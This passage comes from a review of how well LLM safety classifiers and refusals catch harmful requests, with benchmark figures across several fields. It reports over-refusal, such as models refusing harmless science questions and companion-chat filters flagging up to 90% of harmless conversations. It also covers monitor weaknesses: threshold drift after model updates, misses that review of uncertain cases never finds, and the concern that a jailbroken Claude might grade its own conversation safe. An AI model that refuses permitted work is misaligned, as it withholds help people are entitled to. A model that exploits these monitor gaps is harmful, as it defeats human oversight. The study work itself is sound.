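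The labels depend on the source of each prompt. Quan and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe because it described a known toxin, without having an expert judge each request. Drug developers also study toxins from venom, so they might regard some of the "unsafe" prompts as ordinary work.

Quan and colleagues also had five general-purpose LLMs judge proteins that other models had designed. The best judge caught only 17.5% of the designs that biological software had predicted to be plausible and toxic, an FSR of 82.5%. This is direct evidence that general-purpose LLMs miss unsafe content, but the task is unusual because the judges had to recognize harm in a string of letters representing a protein. The reference labels also came from prediction software, not laboratory tests.

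### Refusals in biology and other sciences

Two larger science tests measure how often LLMs refuse requests, not how often they label requests unsafe. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 biology prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer, all written by 15 experts. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones with similar vocabulary, all generated by LLMs. Its questions cover 12 disciplines, including chemistry, medicine, economics and law.

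The 52 LLMs in *BioTIER* refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and most of them answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The 19 standard LLMs in *SciHazard* refused between 12.5% and 82.2% of the hazardous questions. The table shows six models that appear in both tests.

| Model | Hazardous biology prompts refused (*BioTIER*) | Hazardous science questions refused (*SciHazard*) | Harmless science questions refused (*SciHazard*) |
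|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 59.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| o3 | 73.1% | 82.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 58.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% | 61.2% | 8.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the hazardous biology prompts but only about half of the hazardous questions across the sciences. Anthropic applies extra protections against biological weapons to its most capable models, and Marshall and colleagues say this is why those models refuse so much more than Haiku 4.5. A high refusal rate in one field is therefore weak evidence about the refusal rate in another.

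Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also refused a larger share of the harmless science questions than of the hazardous ones. They may have reacted more to alarming words than to the information requested. Some labels may also be wrong, because three LLMs rated how hazardous each question was, and human experts decided only the cases where the LLMs tied or refused to answer.

A model can answer a hazardous request without having judged it safe. It may recognise the danger and give a harmless general answer, or it may try to help but lack the knowledge. GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions in *SciHazard*, but its answers had the lowest average harm score of the 19 standard LLMs, at 1.8 out of 5. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 81.4% of the questions, but its answers to the rest averaged 3.4. Counting every answer as a miss would greatly overstate how dangerous GPT-5.4's answers were.

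The protein-design test shows the same thing. Ten of the 32 LLMs refused none of the toxin prompts. Depending on the model, 0% to 24.4% of their responses contained a protein that the software predicted to be plausible and toxic. Quan and colleagues include a response in which GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning addresses the safety of the request, but the model still complies.

Refusal rates can change quickly too. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed steady, at about 95%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July were blocks by Google's service rather than written refusals by the model. *BioTIER* counts both as refusals, so its rates describe the whole service a user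 reaches.

An average across topics can also hide a weakness on one of them. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

### Education

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three Llama Guard models on prompts that a student might write. Mistral-7B, a small LLM, wrote five harmful prompts for each of 13 real incidents involving AI and education, as well as 65 safe prompts about education.

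The three models caught 48% to 51% of the 65 unsafe prompts, missing about half. Llama Guard 3 8B caught the most, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 63%. The true interval is probably wider, because five prompts about the same incident are likely to resemble each other. Llama Guard 3 8B's FUR was about 7%, calculated from its recall and its accuracy of 72%.

It is unclear how many of these misses were failures to apply the model's own policy. Kong classed 37 of the 65 unsafe prompts as academic dishonesty, such as asking for help cheating on a maths test. Another 23 concern inaccurate knowledge or a lack of critical thinking. Llama Guard's policy may not cover any of this, and Kong asked the models for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" without listing any harms. Each model missed 32 to 34 prompts, and Kong doesn't break these down by category, so all of a model's misses could have been about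 cheating.

A school that wants to block cheating would still have a problem, because Llama Guard would let many of these requests through. But the result doesn't show that Llama Guard misses half of the requests that endanger children. The test contains no prompts about sexual exploitation, for example, and only five about academic stress and anxiety.

### Misinformation in eight languages

Policy also explains much of the change in results on a misinformation test. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims from fact-checking sources in eight parts of the world and turned them into 440 requests for an article. They then varied the countries, politicians and other details to make about 84,000 prompts in each of eight languages. The table shows the share of prompts that each of three generations of Llama Guard labelled safe.

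| Language | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 99.3% | 89.8% | 49.7% |
| Arabic | 94.5% | 95.0% | 53.3% |
| English | 95.8% | 93.9% | 57.4% |
| Nepali | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.8% |
| French | 98.5% | 91.7% | 62.2% |
| Turkish | 99.8% | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Farsi | 99.8% | 95.3% | 68.1% |
| Igbo | 98.6% | 97.6% | 90.9% |

The English FSR fell from 94% to 57% between the second and third generations. Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a new category for defamation. Many of the remaining misses also fall outside the policy. For example, a request for an article saying that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration doesn't defame anyone or mislead anyone about how to vote.

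Some of the labels are also doubtful, because Khan and colleagues used the same templates for every country, and a claim that is false about one country may be true about another. For example, one template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus. That would be a normal news story in a country that had two cases, and a classifier that reads only the prompt can't check whether the country did.

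Khan and colleagues conclude that classifiers are much less effective in languages with little training data. Llama Guard 3 missed 91% of the prompts in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, which supports this conclusion. The other languages don't show a clear pattern. The model missed fewer prompts in Urdu than in English, and about the same share in Nepali as in English. The test has no safe prompts, so the lower FSR in Urdu could also mean that the model flags more prompts of every kind in Urdu.

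A miss matters more in a language where the main model rarely refuses. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the false article in more than 97% of the Nepali cases that a native speaker checked, so almost every Nepali request that Llama Guard missed would have produced a false article.

### The same request in two scripts

The Bangla test by Kabir and colleagues separates the effect of language from the effect of policy better than the misinformation test does. It uses the same prompts in Bangla script and in the Latin alphabet, which many Bangla speakers use online. The labels stay the same, so a change in the FSR must come from the script or from conversion errors.

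| Classifier | Bangla script: FSR | Bangla script: FUR | Latin alphabet: FSR | Latin alphabet: FUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose LLMs, average | 47.0% | 0.8% | 63.4% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 1.1% | 54.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 0.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 1.0% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 2.3% | 60.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 10.6% | 62.9% | 4.7% |
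| BanglaShield | 0.7% | about 2.5% | 0.4% | about 3.4% |

The average FSR of the six general-purpose LLMs rose by about 16 percentage points when the prompts were in the Latin alphabet. Gemma 4 31B's FSR barely changed, while Cohere's Command A+ went from missing about half of the unsafe prompts to missing 87.8%. PolyGuard and IndicGuard, two multilingual guard models, missed roughly twice as many unsafe prompts as before. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but it also flagged about a fifth of the safe prompts.

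A program converted the prompts and nobody checked the results by hand, so garbled text may have caused some of the added misses. Mixing English, Hindi or Urdu words into the Bangla prompts had a much smaller effect, raising the LLMs' average FSR to 49.1%.

The high FSR in Bangla script is harder to interpret than the increase. Kabir and colleagues converted labels from existing datasets by rule to four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Their prompt to the LLMs named the levels but didn't define them. About 23% of the unsafe prompts are only offensive and ask for no harmful help, so an LLM could reasonably label some of them safe. But differences over what counts as offensive can't explain why the LLMs also labelled 34% of the severe prompts safe, since that level includes requests for help with crimes, weapons and self-harm.

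Guard models also did better on severe prompts. In Bangla script, Llama Guard 3 caught 64% of severe prompts, 33% of harmful ones and 27% of offensive ones. PolyGuard and IndicGuard each caught about 84% of severe prompts.

Kabir and colleagues' own classifier, BanglaShield, missed fewer than 1% of the unsafe prompts. As with BioSafe-Guard, its training and test prompts came from the same sources. It may also have scored well partly because it learned to recognise the templated product complaints that make up most of the safe prompts. Its FSR on messages from real users could therefore be much higher.

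### Asylum advice in English and Farsi

Classifiers can also be too strict outside English. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three LLMs answered them, and three classifiers checked the 180 answers against a written policy. Some harmful advice in this field would seem harmless under a general policy. For example, advising a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to arrest.

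One of the classifiers, the general-purpose LLM GPT-5-nano, flagged 29 of the 180 answers as breaking the English version of the policy, while a human reviewer failed only 7. At least 22 of those flags were false alarms by the reviewer's standard, for a FUR of at least 13%. Its FSR is unknown because the published totals don't show how many of the 7 answers the reviewer failed were among those it flagged. The reviewer allowed an answer up to three violations before failing it, so GPT-5-nano may have applied a stricter standard.

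The two other classifiers gave scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Glider scored answers lower than the reviewer did, and FlowJudge scored them higher. FlowJudge's scores exceeded the reviewer's by more for Farsi answers than for English ones, so an operator who used it to block low-scoring answers could miss more harm in Farsi.

The policy's language also affected the verdicts, even though both versions had the same meaning. When the policy was in Farsi instead of English, Glider's score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 37% to 53% of the answers, depending on which LLM wrote them. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict on 10% to 22% of the answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never changed that much, perhaps because it gave nearly everything a high score. With 30 questions and one reviewer, the test is too small to estimate error rates, but it shows that translating a policy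 can change how a classifier applies it.

### False alarms in companion chats

Conversations with AI companions provide the clearest evidence against a general tendency to miss harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected screenshots that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit, and asked 20 general-purpose LLMs to sort 2,123 of the conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". On the 465 harmless conversations, FURs ranged from 3% to 90%, with a median of 26%. GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%. Some models treated fictional danger in a role-play as real aggression.

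These FURs are almost certainly higher than they would be on ordinary chats. Ren and colleagues screened 43,851 conversations with six LLMs and kept only those that at least four flagged as possibly unsafe. So most of the six LLMs had already wrongly flagged each harmless conversation in the test.

The same selection also excluded harmful conversations that most of the six LLMs overlooked, so a model that catches every unsafe conversation in the test could still often miss harm in companion chats. Ren and colleagues also don't report an FSR. Their accuracy figures count a harmful conversation as an error if the model picks the wrong kind of harm, even though a filter would still have caught it.

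Of the 20 models, Qwen3-4B with reasoning had the lowest FUR, at 3%, and Mistral Medium 3 had the highest, at 90%. An operator who chose among them by FSR alone could end up with a filter that blocks nearly every borderline conversation.

### Where classifiers miss the most

The table lists the classifier tests. It leaves out *BioTIER* and *SciHazard*, which measure refusals, and the asylum test, which doesn't give enough detail to calculate an FSR.

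| Field | Classifier | FSR | FUR | Unsafe items | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.4% | 6.4% or 7.4% | 1,100 | LLM drafts, revised by people with medical backgrounds |
| Medicine | ShieldGemma 2B | 1.5% or 5.1% | 1.3% or 5.3% | 1,100 | Same |
| Medicine | OpenAI moderation endpoint | 54% | 0.1% or 0.2% | 1,100 | Same |
| Protein design | Llama Guard 3 8B | 16% | 11.3% | 631 | Database of known toxins |
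| Protein design | ShieldGemma 9B | 75% | 9.3% | 631 | Same |
| Protein design | BioSafe-Guard | 1.1% | 1.0% | 631 | Same |
| Education | Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | about 7% | 65 | LLM told to write harmful prompts |
| Misinformation, English | Llama Guard 3 8B | 57% | Not measured | about 84,000, from 440 templates | Fact-checks of the original claims |
| Misinformation, Igbo | Llama Guard 3 8B | 91% | Not measured | about 84,000, from 440 templates | Same |
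| Bangla script | Six general-purpose LLMs | 47% | 0.8% | 1,351 | Labels from older datasets, converted by rule |
| Bangla in the Latin alphabet | Six general-purpose LLMs | 63% | 1.9% | 1,351 | Same |
| Companion chats | 20 general-purpose LLMs | Not reported | 3% to 90% | 1,658 | One person, who revised the labels after seeing LLM votes |

In several of these tests, the classifier missed many unsafe requests in a specialist field. ShieldGemma missed most of the protein-design prompts, OpenAI's endpoint missed more than half of the medical queries, and Llama Guard 3 missed about half or more of the prompts on education and misinformation. Many of Llama Guard 3's misses could be due to a gap in its policy, and an operator might fix those by choosing a classifier that accepts the operator's own written rules.

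Small guard models missed far fewer unsafe requests in medicine, where Llama Guard caught 98.6% of harmful queries and ShieldGemma caught either 94.9% or 98.5%. The domain guard models also missed very few, though only on prompts similar to their training data.

The Bangla test is the only one in the table that measures how often general-purpose LLMs label unsafe requests as safe, and its prompts cover many kinds of harm rather than one profession. The medical and education tests didn't include general-purpose LLMs as classifiers, and the protein test used them only to judge finished designs. None of the classifier tests in the table covers finance.

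## Experiments that try to lower the false safe rate

An operator can reduce any classifier's FSR by lowering its threshold, but this raises the FUR. A change improves the classifier itself only if it prevents misses without adding many false alarms. The largest gains have come from telling the classifier what the operator counts as unsafe and from training it on the kind of text it will check. Asking a model to reason before it answers can raise the FSR when the operator allows few false alarms.

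### Writing the policy into the prompt

Many misses in the tests above may come from harms that the classifier's policy doesn't cover. The simplest remedy is to put the operator's policy in the classifier's prompt. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested this on prompts to AI coding assistants. The unsafe prompts contained passwords, personal data or confidential business information, or tried to manipulate the classifier. They kept the model (GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B) and the 927 test prompts the same and changed only the instructions.

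| Instructions | FSR | FUR |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy in prose | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Same policy in JSON, a structured data format | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| One-line instruction | 39.9% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant text as long as the policy | 40.8% | 13.8% |

The full policy prevented more than 90% of the misses that occurred with the one-line instruction. The irrelevant Wikipedia text didn't help, so the improvement came from the policy's content, not the prompt's length. If 1% of prompts were unsafe, the full policy would have a lower expected cost than the one-line instruction when λ was above about 4.

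The one-line instruction's 1.6% false alarm rate may leave out many safe prompts that the model sent to human review. Sending a sensitive prompt to review counted as a catch, but the paper's formula for false alarms counts only safe prompts that the model blocked. The instruction's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 83%, but the paper reports 64.6%.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, the prose version missed about half as many sensitive prompts as the JSON version but wrongly blocked more than twice as many safe ones. They conclude that prose works better, but at 1% prevalence the published rates support this only when λ is above about 44.

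The one-line instruction is a weak baseline because it asked for a verdict of allow, block or review without explaining what counted as sensitive. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) had 23 models judge whether a coding agent's next action broke any of 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. The baseline in this test was stronger because it included a one-sentence definition of each rule. Beno then added examples of what each rule covered and counterexamples of what it didn't.

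The FSR fell on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and the FUR fell on 21 of them. For Jev 1.14, the FSR fell from 10.7% to 1.8% and the FUR from 2.5% to 0.8%. These rates count each rule separately. Each action was checked against 23 rules, so a FUR of 2.5% per rule led to interruptions on 30.6% of harmless actions. The examples lowered that figure to 4.8%.

A short definition leaves the boundary unclear, so clarifying it can reduce both errors at once. Some of the harmless test actions closely resembled violations, such as a trial run of a deletion command that deletes nothing. To check whether the models were only matching command names, Beno replaced the names in the examples with general descriptions. Recall changed by half a point or less for the ten strongest models but fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Three strong models also did about as well when the same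 boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs.

Some of this gain came from telling the models how the test would be marked, because the longer rules stated boundaries that the labellers had used but the short definitions left out. The gain is still useful, since an operator would want a classifier to know its boundaries, but it doesn't show that the models became better at recognising harm in general. LLMs also wrote the test actions and the labels, and Beno works for a company that sells this kind of product. On 16 scenarios written after the first tests, the examples lowered the FSR of 22 of the 23 models. Jev's fell from 15.4% to 4.4%.

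#### When the policy doesn't help

The model has to be able to apply the policy. When Park and colleagues gave their policy to Llama 3.1 8B, it missed 35.9% of the sensitive prompts (its FSR) and flagged 14.7% of the safe ones (its FUR). Ministral 8B, a model of the same size, missed 10.3% and flagged 6.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 13.6% and flagged 1.8%.

Special training can also make a model less responsive to the operator's rules. *LPG* (2026) tested this by removing only the rule that an unsafe item broke, so that the correct label became safe. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose LLM, changed its verdict to safe on 64% of these items, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model, did so on 36%. DynaGuard may therefore keep enforcing a rule after an operator deletes it from the policy. When the whole policy was missing, all the models labelled almost everything safe.

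Longer policies don't always help. *PL-Guard* (2026) tested a classifier that turns a policy into logical rules, and found that adding detail to an already detailed policy changed neither error rate.

Changing the policy can't help a classifier find violations in text it never receives. Beno cut 20 very long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, and 19 of the 21 models tested lost between 9 and 39 points of recall. Ten models that caught every violation in the full versions caught only 65.2% in the shortened ones. The sample is small, but an operator that shortens long inputs to save money should measure the FSR on the shortened text.

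### Training on the text the classifier will check

A classifier trained on the right policy can still miss harmful text when its training data differs from the text it has to classify. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) studied a small self-harm classifier trained on Reddit posts, with unsafe examples from the SuicideWatch forum and safe ones from a forum for teenagers. The classifier did well on other posts from the same forums, but much worse on machine-written text and on logs from an LLM service.

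| Classifier | Text tested | FSR | FUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reddit posts | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Original | The same posts, paraphrased by a model | 30.2% | 1.9% |
| Original | LLM logs | 64.0% | 0.4% |
| Retrained | LLM logs | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Zhang and Ren's figures show a much larger problem with misses than with false refusals, which they describe as the main problem. The FUR was lower on the logs than on Reddit, but precision fell to 30% because unsafe items were so rare. The published rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries were unsafe. The classifier caught 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms.

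The paraphrases were meant to change each post's style but keep its meaning, though some lost part of it. In one published example, the paraphrase left out the sentence in which the writer says they feel alone, and the classifier's label changed from unsafe to safe. Some of the rise in the FSR may therefore come from lost content.

Zhang and Ren ran the classifier on the LLM logs and had people check everything it flagged. They then retrained it on the original safe and unsafe posts, adding the false alarms as a third class, "neutral". On the 20,000 log entries, misses fell from 57 to 6 and false alarms from 74 to 18. A simpler version, which kept two classes and replaced the safe Reddit posts with the false alarms, had 4 misses and 28 false alarms.

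It is not obvious why adding safe text prevented so many misses. The original classifier may have learned to tell the two forums apart by their style, and safe examples in a different style may have made it rely more on what the text said about self-harm.

The improvement is large, but the new FSR is uncertain. With 6 misses among 89 unsafe entries, the 95% interval is about 3% to 14%. The new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so the classifier may do worse on another service's traffic, as BioSafe-Guard did on reworded prompts. The test also kept only entries that all five annotators labelled the same way, which removed the ambiguous cases a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

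#### Training on expert judgements

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained a classifier to recognise harmful personal advice. They needed it to protect 2,302 people discussing their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o. Professionals such as doctors, therapists and career coaches graded examples of advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). After training on these grades, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at distinguishing safe and harmful advice rose from 77% to 96%.

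The paper doesn't give the FSR or the FUR, but we can use its accuracy figures to limit the possible values. Half of the 440 test items were harmful, so accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. The FSR and the FUR therefore added up to about 46 percentage points before training and 8 points after it. The FSR could have been anywhere from zero to about 46% before training and was at most about 8% afterward, so we don't know how much training lowered it.

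The test was also easier than judging real advice, because Luettgau and colleagues left out examples with a harm level of 2, the middle of the scale, and examples on which the graders strongly disagreed. Even the experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health, which is barely better than chance.

GPT-4o, a larger model, did nearly as well without training, reaching 93% on the same task with only a prompt. The 19-point gain therefore mostly shows how far training can bring a small model towards a large one. It is less informative about how much training would help an operator that can already afford the large model. The small model is still cheaper to run on every message.

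### Reasoning before the verdict

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually improves accuracy. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning also improved accuracy in safety classification, but raised the FSR when the operator limited the FUR to 1%. The FSR of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B classifier mentioned earlier rose from 60% to 86%. The FSR of QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning that had no extra safety training, was 69% with reasoning switched off and 83% with it on.

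The cause is overconfidence. Chegini and colleagues stopped the models at each step of their reasoning and measured the probability the models would give to the label "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% by the end. Across the prompts that the models wrongly flagged, it climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave more scores between 30% and 70%, and its wrong scores tended to be less extreme.

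Suppose reasoning gives 150 of 1,000 safe queries a score above 99%. To get the FUR down to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until only 10 of them are still above it. The new threshold is then somewhere between 99% and 100%. Most of the correctly flagged unsafe queries also score in that range, so the classifier now misses many of them. If the wrongly flagged safe queries had scored 60% and the correctly flagged unsafe ones 90%, a threshold of 80% would have separated them.

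The fine-tuned model's FSR with reasoning depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts:

| FUR | FSR with reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 86.2% |
| 3% | 67.8% |
| 5% | 54.0% |
| 15.3% (default threshold) | 23.1% |

With reasoning, the model needed a FUR of 3% to 5% to match its FSR at a 1% FUR without reasoning. Fine-tuning increased this difference because, at a 1% FUR, it improved recall when the model answered directly and reduced it when the model reasoned first. Some datasets also had much worse results than the averages. On HarmBench responses, the reasoning version caught 89% of unsafe items at its default threshold but none at a 1% FUR.

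These models are now old, but the newer LLMs that Ovalle and colleagues tested also missed many more unsafe queries under a tight cap on the FUR.

Chegini and colleagues tried several ways to keep the benefits of reasoning. Telling QwQ-32B to label text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a FUR of 1%. Overall, the models still did better at this FUR without reasoning. Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using the probability it assigned to its label. With stated confidence, average recall at a 1% FUR was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without.

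Averaging the scores from both modes looked more promising, but it was tested on a different task, checking whether the supplied documents supported an answer. On one set of questions about COVID-19, averaging caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at a 1% FUR, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. The gain may not carry over to safety classification, which would need its own test, and the operator would have to run the model twice on every query.

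### Calibration and human review

Overconfidence is easy to reduce, but reducing it doesn't necessarily prevent any misses. In Safety-Flag, Hu found that the six open general-purpose LLMs were 94% confident on average but right only 74% of the time. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a fixed number, T:

log-odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

new log-odds = old log-odds ÷ T

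The best T for Gemma-2-9B was 6.2, which turns a score of 99% into about 68% and a score of 1% into about 32%. Across the six models, scaling reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling never moves a score across 50%, so it changed none of the labels at that threshold and left the FSR and the FUR the same.

Calibration can affect the FSR if the operator uses the scores to set a different threshold. With λ at 10, the threshold is about 9%. Gemma's raw score of 1% is below the threshold, but the corrected score of 32% is above it, so the operator would flag the query. This assumes that half the traffic is unsafe, as in Hu's test set. On traffic with fewer unsafe queries, adjusting for prevalence would move many of these scores back below 9%.

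Confidence scores can also help an operator decide which queries to send to human reviewers. Hu calculated each model's error rate on the items that would remain if reviewers took the half on which it was least confident. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate was 4.4% on the remaining half, compared with 13.6% on all the items. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B's fell by a much smaller proportion, from about 32% to 24.7%.

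These total error rates combine misses and false alarms, but they allow a rough estimate of the FSR. The test had about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Reviewers checked half of all the items, and Qwen made about 31 errors on the rest. If reviewers corrected every error in their half, the FSR of the whole system would be about 4.4% even if all 31 remaining errors were misses, down from 8.7% for Qwen alone.

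OLMo made about 173 errors in the half that nobody reviewed. It raised only about 70 false alarms in the entire test, so at least 100 of those errors must have been misses. Even with perfect reviewers, the system's FSR would therefore be between 15% and 25%. This is better than OLMo's 54% without review, but reviewers who see only uncertain cases would never find the many harmful items that the model confidently labelled safe.

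Reviewing half of all traffic is also unrealistic for a large service, since a million queries a day would require 500,000 daily reviews. If the service reviewed fewer queries, more of the confident misses would go undetected, so random checks of passed queries would matter more.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

A classifier that meets its targets when installed can miss them after a software update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Probes need little extra compute because the main model already computes the activations, but updating the main model changes those activations.

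Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to give a FUR of 1%, then updated the main model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 18 cases, covering 16 public updates. The FUR at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of safe queries.

AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so it did not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a random unsafe query scores higher than a random safe one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more safe queries end up above the threshold. More unsafe queries would too, which would lower the FSR. Lowering every score would let more unsafe queries through, and users would be unlikely to complain about it.

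It is hard to estimate from 18 cases how often this happens. Shire and Kim found eight of the ten large increases in the first nine cases they tested and two in the other nine. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The results apply directly only to probes. A separate guard model doesn't change when the main model does, but an operator that uses a general-purpose LLM through a company's service could see a similar shift when the company updates it.

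The operator can repair this by keeping a set of safe prompts, scoring them again after each update, and moving the threshold to the point where 1% of them score above it. In the first nine cases, this brought the average FUR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. It doesn't measure the FSR. For that, the operator also has to keep a set of labelled unsafe prompts and run them through the updated system.

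## What deployed systems reveal about their misses

Once a classifier is running, reviewers usually read only the queries it flags. They can calculate its precision by counting how many flags were right, but measuring the FSR takes extra work, such as checking a random sample of the queries that passed.

Users also help operators find false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5 switch to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

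In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. It didn't report how misses changed, saying only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and harmful uses. The 85% figure doesn't measure misses. If 50 of every 10,000 earlier switches involved harmful queries, an 85% drop would leave 1,500 switches whether the new version caught all 50 of those queries or only 25.

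The number of unsafe items a classifier catches doesn't reveal its FSR either. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the US. Matching files against known material led to 12,614 of these reports, and a classifier for new material led to 2,018. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that hotline figures reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. If the number of reports from the classifier doubled, the classifier might have improved, or users might have uploaded more abuse material.

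### Grading a classifier with a stronger model

An operator can look for misses on a larger scale by having a stronger model judge the same conversations and treating its verdicts as correct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at Anthropic to test a method in which Claude judges its own conversations.

After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. The check adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports under 2% extra computation, compared with nearly a quarter for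 some separate safety models.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% FUR. If the stronger classifier is right, its FSR is 22% overall and 6% for high-priority conversations, so at least three-quarters of the conversations self-assessment missed were lower-priority.

The 22% leaves out any harm that both models overlook. Suppose 1,250 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of them and overlooks 250. Self-assessment catches 780 of the 1,000, so its measured FSR is 22%. Its true FSR depends on how it handles the other 250:

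| Catches among the 250 overlooked conversations | True FSR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6% |
| 25 | 35.6% |
| 195 | 22.0% |
| 250 | 17.6% |

The measured rate is correct only if self-assessment catches the same share of both groups. It probably does worse on the overlooked group, because Claude learned the task from a stronger model. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview used the full safety rules to write the example assessments for Claude's training. A second stage of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priorities close to that teacher's. If the teacher misses some kind of harm, Claude may learn to miss it too. If the teacher also did the grading, the 78% partly measures how closely Claude's assessments match the teacher's.

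Claude did learn to recognise harms that were missing from its training data, though. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing harm barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This rare evidence about a financial harm suggests a fairly low FSR. But if a stronger model supplied the labels here too, the test measured recall only on the fraud that the stronger model recognised.

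The result may not carry over to smaller models. In a comparison of four model sizes, recall at a FUR of 1% was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest.

The stronger classifier's own false alarms can also inflate the FSR, as mislabelled items do in any test set. Its misses could inflate self-assessment's FUR, because harm that only self-assessment detects counts as a false alarm.

Self-assessment in live use has provided better evidence that other safeguards miss harm. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer using Claude through Anthropic's API. These findings don't give an FSR for the other methods, because nobody knows how much misuse all of them missed. A large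 count from one customer may also result from a classifier making the same error thousands of times.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects to having the same model answer the user and judge the conversation. A prompt that gets Claude to help with something harmful might also get it to label the conversation safe. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting context, but a prompt that worked on Claude won't necessarily work on it. If O'Shei is right, self-assessment will miss a larger share of harmful conversations when Claude helped than when it refused. Anthropic could test this by calculating the FSR separately for the two groups, since each assessment records whether Claude refused.

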